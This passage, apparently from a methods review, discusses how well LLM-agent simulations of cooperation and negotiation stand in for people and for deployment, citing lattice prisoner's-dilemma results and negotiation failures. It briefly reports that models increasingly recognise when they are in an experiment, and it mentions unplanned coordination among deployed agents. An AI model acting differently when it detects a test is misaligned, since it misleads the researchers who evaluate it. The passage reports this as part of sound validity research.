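Researchers can disguise a game to make agents less likely to recognise it. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, called the two moves of the prisoner's dilemma "green" and "brown". A stronger check is to run an undisguised and a disguised version with the same payoffs. If the agents behave alike in both, recognition probably isn't responsible for the result. Researchers can also ask each agent after the run what it thought the experiment was about.

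### Models that change or disappear

If a company updates or withdraws a model it hosts, nobody outside the company can repeat experiments that used it. Even a change to a model's later training can alter how a group of agents behaves. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared standard Llama 3.1 models with copies in which other developers had altered the alignment, the training that steers an assistant's behaviour. The altered copies cooperated at systematically different levels.

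Newer models may also recognize experiments more often. In an earlier pilot by Zhou and colleagues, older models guessed the purpose 50.8% of the time, while newer models did so 65.2% of the time in the later test. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so the different selection of experiments may account for some of the increase.

Model versions can change within a single project. In their October study, Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the prisoner's dilemma and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the social network. If DeepSeek seems more sensitive to wording in one setting than in the other, the model version could be the reason. After an outage at the provider, Andric had to discard and rerun a batch of GPT-5.2 negotiations.

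Researchers should record each model's exact version, the settings and the dates, and include at least one open-weight model, because anyone can store a copy of it. A company can also keep a small set of scenarios and rerun them whenever a model changes. Without these reruns, it has no good reason to assume that earlier results about cooperation still apply to its current agents.

### Matching group totals with the wrong individuals

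A simulation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated a large human experiment with language-model agents. Each player played the prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours in a network at once. A player earned 7 units from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

The researchers tried nine open-weight models on a lattice of 625 players and kept the one whose overall cooperation came closest to people's, a version of Llama 4. They then used it on the lattice and on an irregular network of 604 players, where some players had many more neighbours than others. In the control conditions, the program rewired the connections every round. The table shows the players' average cooperation rate and the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differed.

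| Condition | People, average | Agents, average | People, spread | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Irregular network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, rewired | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Irregular network, rewired | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages are within about nine points of the human figures, and cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. The researchers chose the best of nine models by its results on the lattice, so some resemblance there is likely by luck, but they didn't use the other three conditions to choose it.

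The agents were less convincing as individuals. Except on the fixed irregular network, they varied far less than people did. The researchers also compared people with imaginary players who all flip the same weighted coin. In two of the four conditions, these players came closer to the human range of behaviour than the agents did. The comparison somewhat favours the coin-flippers, because the researchers set the coin's weight to the human average.

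The agents also followed different rules from people. People responded roughly linearly to the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, while the agents often responded more steeply. On the fixed lattice, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't correct these differences in rules.

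A simulation that gets only a group's average cooperation rate right can't predict how the group will respond to a policy, because groups with the same average can respond differently. Suppose that in one group of 100, 40 members always cooperate and 60 never do, while in another, everyone cooperates 40% of the time. If a policy causes the ten most cooperative members to leave each group, cooperation falls to 30 out of 90, or 33%, in the first group but stays at 40% in the second.

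### Varied negotiations with one ending

Andric found a different mismatch. The agents' moves looked varied and plausible, but the endings hardly varied. Five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left open. Two of the three scenarios were about limits on bank trading, and the third was about emergency power cuts. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

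Without a notebook for tracking the negotiation, agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Switching on the models' reasoning mode, which generates private reasoning before an answer, did not change the outcomes. In the power-cut scenario, DeepSeek agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. All 15 runs still ended without agreement, so a researcher who looked only at the variety of moves would have wrongly thought the agents were negotiating well.

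Agents that used the notebook reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs. Before each turn, each agent wrote down its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, its assessment of its opponents and the open issues. In tests with Gemini, a longer output limit, other kinds of notes, free private thinking and a ready-made summary of which agents had softened their positions did not produce agreements. Writing the record seems to matter, though the reason is unclear.

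Holding out may have been a sensible choice, since the prompt attached no penalty to leaving the decision to the authority. Andric replies that scripted agents could reach agreement under the same rules. Agents that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, while those that conceded only after someone else had conceded never reached it. The scenarios had no payoffs, so these runs show that agreement was possible but not that it was in an agent's interest.

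The simulations had no matched human group for comparison either. In real negotiations over regulations in the United States, the parties reach full consensus about a third of the time, so both near-universal failure and frequent success with the notebook look unlike human results. That comparison is loose, but it makes either version a poor basis for predicting how real stakeholders would settle a dispute.

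### Why studies of AI agents are less exposed

When agents behave too uniformly to simulate people, the results can still be useful for understanding the agents. For example, the 314 failed negotiations are a reason for caution about letting similar agents negotiate, whether or not people would have done better.

Simulations of people also have difficulty representing time. In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) imagine a simulation of how consumers take up a new product. In a rule-based model, one step can represent a year. Language-model agents hold conversations that would take people minutes, and there is no established way for a modeller to make one such conversation represent a year of influence. This problem doesn't arise when the conversations themselves are the subject. Zeng and colleagues add that a task-oriented agent's value depends on how well it does the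 task, not on how well it imitates a person.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents four tasks from research on human teams, including trading goods and giving directions from a map. It varies the limits on messages, the information agents can see and the size of the group. It also compares an ordinary persona with a prompt based on theories of teamwork. Which prompt worked better depended on the task. That result is useful to someone building a team of agents, even if the agents don't resemble people.

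Studies of AI agents still have to show that their results hold for more than one prompt and one scenario. Andric's agents failed without the notebook and mostly succeeded with it, although the base models were the same. The failures show that these models rarely reached agreement with that scaffold in that scenario, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models can't negotiate.

### From a test scenario to deployment

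The most direct way to test whether simulation results carry over to real jobs would be to use the same agents in both, but no published comparison of this kind seems to exist. Any judgment therefore rests mostly on how the two settings differ.

Real stakes are the most obvious difference between a simulation and actual use, but they affect agents differently from people. A person in an experiment may care more about a month's salary than about a few dollars, whereas a language model doesn't keep the money in either case and learns about the stakes only through text. Its behaviour may change if the text makes a situation seem real, or if the operator adds warnings and approval steps because mistakes are expensive. A test can include those warnings and steps without risking any money.

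Tools give agents more possible actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can only cooperate or defect, but an agent with email and a shared drive can ask for more time, copy a file or bring in a third party. Deployed agents may also coordinate in ways nobody planned, and a test that allows only a few moves can miss this. A test should therefore give agents working copies of their real tools, with the same permissions.

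Users leave out information, make contradictory requests and sometimes try to manipulate the agent. Scripted users can reproduce the common cases, but designers can script only what they have thought of. Replaying real requests, with personal details removed, would cover more, though a recorded user can't respond to what the new agent does.

Deployment conditions also change over time. Operators rewrite prompts after failures, users discover which requests work, and other companies adjust their agents in response. If a buyer's agent always accepts the third offer, sellers will eventually learn to make two bad offers first. A test with fixed partners doesn't measure how the agent performs after others have learned to exploit it.

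A company could test directly whether simulated results hold in live use by comparing two designs in simulation, recording a prediction, and then randomly assigning a small share of suitable live cases to each. Suppose design A completes 80% of orders and design B 70% in simulation, but 60% and 50% in live use. The simulation overestimated both designs but correctly predicted which was better and by how much. If B did better in live use, the company could run the live cases in the simulation, adding tools, users or other conditions one at a time until B came out ahead there too.
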